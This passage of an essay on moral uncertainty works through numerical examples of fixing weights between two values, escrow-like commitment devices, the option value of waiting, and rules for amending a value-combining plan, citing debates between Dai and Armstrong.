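| Plan | A's share, small world | A's share, large world | Expected utility for A | Expected utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Negotiated plan, if A can't leave | 0 | 0.9 | 44.55 | 0.55 |
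| Same plan, with 0.2 to keep A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 44.65 | 0.45 |
| New plan that gives B 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 39.7 | 0.5 |
| New plan that gives B 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 34.75 | 0.55 |

Adding 0.2 to A's share in the small world and changing nothing else leaves B worse off than an even split would, so B would reject that plan in advance. To get B's agreement, A has to accept less of the large world. If B gets no more than it would from an even split, the most A can gain falls from 24.5 to 14.7, so A keeps 60% of the gain. If B insists on the 0.55 it would have had under the negotiated plan, A's gain falls from 19.55 to 9.75, or about half.

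More generally, if A can get a share q of the small world by leaving, it keeps a fraction 1 − 2q of its largest possible gain. That fraction is zero when q is 1/2, because A can then get as much by leaving as from an even split.

As with the original negotiated plan, changing the weights isn't enough to produce these shares, so the agent has to write the shares into the plan. Marimon and Werner (2021) note that problems of this kind can have several equally good solutions when utilities are linear.

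Before the size is known, A would benefit from giving up its power to leave. Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow*, studies one way to do this, in which a person puts part of their income in escrow and loses it if they break the agreement. He shows that even a small deposit improves the insurance they can get, and that a large enough one can make full insurance possible. But a fixed deposit doesn't help if people can hide their income, because it gives them no extra reason to report a good year.

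In the two-world example, suppose A would lose a deposit worth 0.1 of the effort in the small world if it left. A would then stay for a share of 0.1 in that world, so its share of the large world can rise to 0.9 while B still expects 0.5. A expects 44.6, which preserves 80% of the largest possible gain.

The same calculation can help a person plan, even though a moral theory can't leave a trade or pay a deposit. Someone who knows they would still put a fifth of their effort into A in a small world should plan for that. They can expect to gain less from the trade, but they are more likely to keep to it.

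### What a plan can foresee

When a party wants new weights because the world is small, it is reacting to a possibility the plan already covered. The agent may have a better reason to change the weights if it learns something the plan left out.

The agent can include facts about the world in the plan relatively easily, by adding a case for each possibility it thinks of. It can also foresee some moral learning. Hänni and Popper showed that a person can update their credences in moral theories while keeping the units fixed, provided they can say how likely a given intuition was under each theory.

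A value that nobody listed is harder to deal with. Suppose someone fixes weights for total utilitarianism and egoism, then comes to believe that wild places matter for their own sake. The plan gives this value no weight, and updating the credences in the two theories won't change that.

### Dai and Armstrong on waiting

Dai objected that people would almost certainly regret normalising once. They could regret it in two ways. If A loses the small world under a trade that was good for both values in advance, A's holder may regret the result without having made a mistake. But if the agent fixes the weights and then discovers a value it had overlooked, the regret suggests that it should have waited or left room for changes. Only the second kind counts against fixing the weights early, because any bet can cause the first.

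Dai preferred to keep options open, partly because normalisation might prove unnecessary if we eventually worked out what our true values are. Armstrong was convinced that no such values exist. We can derive a set of values from a person's behaviour and thoughts, but the result depends on our assumptions. We have no principled way to choose between those assumptions, apart from the person's own contradictory and incomplete views about which values to have.

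Dai agreed that this was the situation in 2019 but didn't see how Armstrong could be sure that it would never improve. Armstrong replied that philosophical progress means finding out what is true, which needn't make things easier. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This was progress even though it made the theory of computation more complicated.

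Armstrong allowed that some sets of moral axioms might be almost objectively better than others, although he thought there was no complete ranking and no best set. That gives people a reason to keep their options open, since further thought could lead them from a worse set to a better one. But if he is right, it would be a mistake to postpone every commitment until philosophers find a final answer.

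### When waiting is worth the cost

Economists have a way to calculate the value of keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area when the development can't be undone and people may later learn more about what the area is worth. Quasi-option value is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. According to the OECD, it depends on irreversibility, uncertainty and an opportunity to learn.

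Suppose a council can develop a valley now for a benefit of 60. The benefit of preserving it is equally likely to be 100 or 0, and a survey will show which within a year. If the council has to make a final decision now, it will develop the valley, since preservation is worth only 50 on average. If it waits, it can preserve the valley when the benefit is 100 and otherwise develop it a year late, for a benefit of 55. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 55 = 77.5. Without the survey, a delay would be worth only 55, so the information adds 22.5.

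The council could do just as well by committing now to follow the survey. Waiting is better than a conditional plan only if the council might learn something the plan doesn't cover. So in the two-world example, the agent doesn't need to wait for news about the size of the world, but it might want more time to think about ethics.

The problem is that the news about the size may arrive while the agent is thinking. Suppose the agent will learn the size within a year and then split its effort evenly if it has no plan. There is also a chance that it will discover a mistake in how it understood both values. An unchangeable plan would then achieve nothing for either value, while an agent that had waited could correct the mistake. If the alternative is to fix the negotiated plan now, the expected utilities are as follows:

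| Chance of a mistake | Fix now: A, B | Wait: A, B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.3, 0.52 | 25, 0.5 | Fixing, for both |
| 20% | 35.6, 0.44 | 25, 0.5 | Fixing for A, waiting for B |
| 50% | 22.3, 0.28 | 25, 0.5 | Waiting, for both |

The agent has to fix the plan to get the trade, but doing so makes any mistake permanent. B has less to gain from the trade than A, so by B's standards waiting is better once the chance of a mistake is above about 9%, compared with about 44% for A. Different terms could narrow this gap, but the agent can also avoid much of the conflict by fixing only part of the plan.

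### Fixing some parts and leaving others open

A scheme for combining values contains units, credences, a list of values and a rule for amending it. The agent can fix each of these at a different time.

The case for fixing the units early is strong, since resetting them can lead to disputes about timing and to plans that are worse by every theory. The agent still has to check that every value gains.

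The agent can leave its credences open to revision. Suppose it keeps dividing A by 50 and B by 1, and a new argument raises its credence in A from 0.5 to 0.9. In the small world, full effort for A adds 0.9 × 1/50 = 0.018 to the total, while full effort for B adds 0.1, so B still gets all the effort. A would get the effort in the small world only if the credence in it rose above about 98%, and would lose it in the large world only if the credence fell below about 34%. The agent can therefore learn a good deal about ethics without undoing the trade.

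The agent can keep the list of values open by reserving some credence for values it hasn't thought of. It might give A and B 0.45 each and reserve the remaining 0.1. If it later discovers a value C and gives it 0.06, it can take this from the reserve without changing the balance between A and B. The size of the reserve is a guess, but having no reserve amounts to assuming that the list is complete.

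C also needs a unit, which the agent should calculate from the same probabilities it used for A and B. Suppose full effort for C achieves 1 in the small world and 99 in the large one, as it does for A. If the agent discovers C after learning that the world is large and uses its present knowledge, it will divide C by 99 instead of 50. C will then have only about half the weight of A for the same credence, just because the agent discovered it later. Using the original even odds avoids this, so the agent would combine early fixing for the values on its first list with counterfactual normalising for later additions.

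The parties should decide early how they can amend the agreement. Otherwise, whoever loses from the news about the size of the world will try to reopen it. Requiring unanimity would protect the trade between A and B, but either of them could then keep C out forever. Majority rule would let C in, but A and C could then vote together to take B's share.

A better approach is to limit the reasons for an amendment. The parties could agree never to change the plan because of a discovery it already covers, but to allow changes for a new value or a moral argument they hadn't considered. A party that has lost might still present its disappointment as a moral insight, just as a driver can exploit an open-minded opponent by making her think of a new possibility at the right moment. A written plan offers some protection, because the parties can check whether it already specified what to do in a small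 world.
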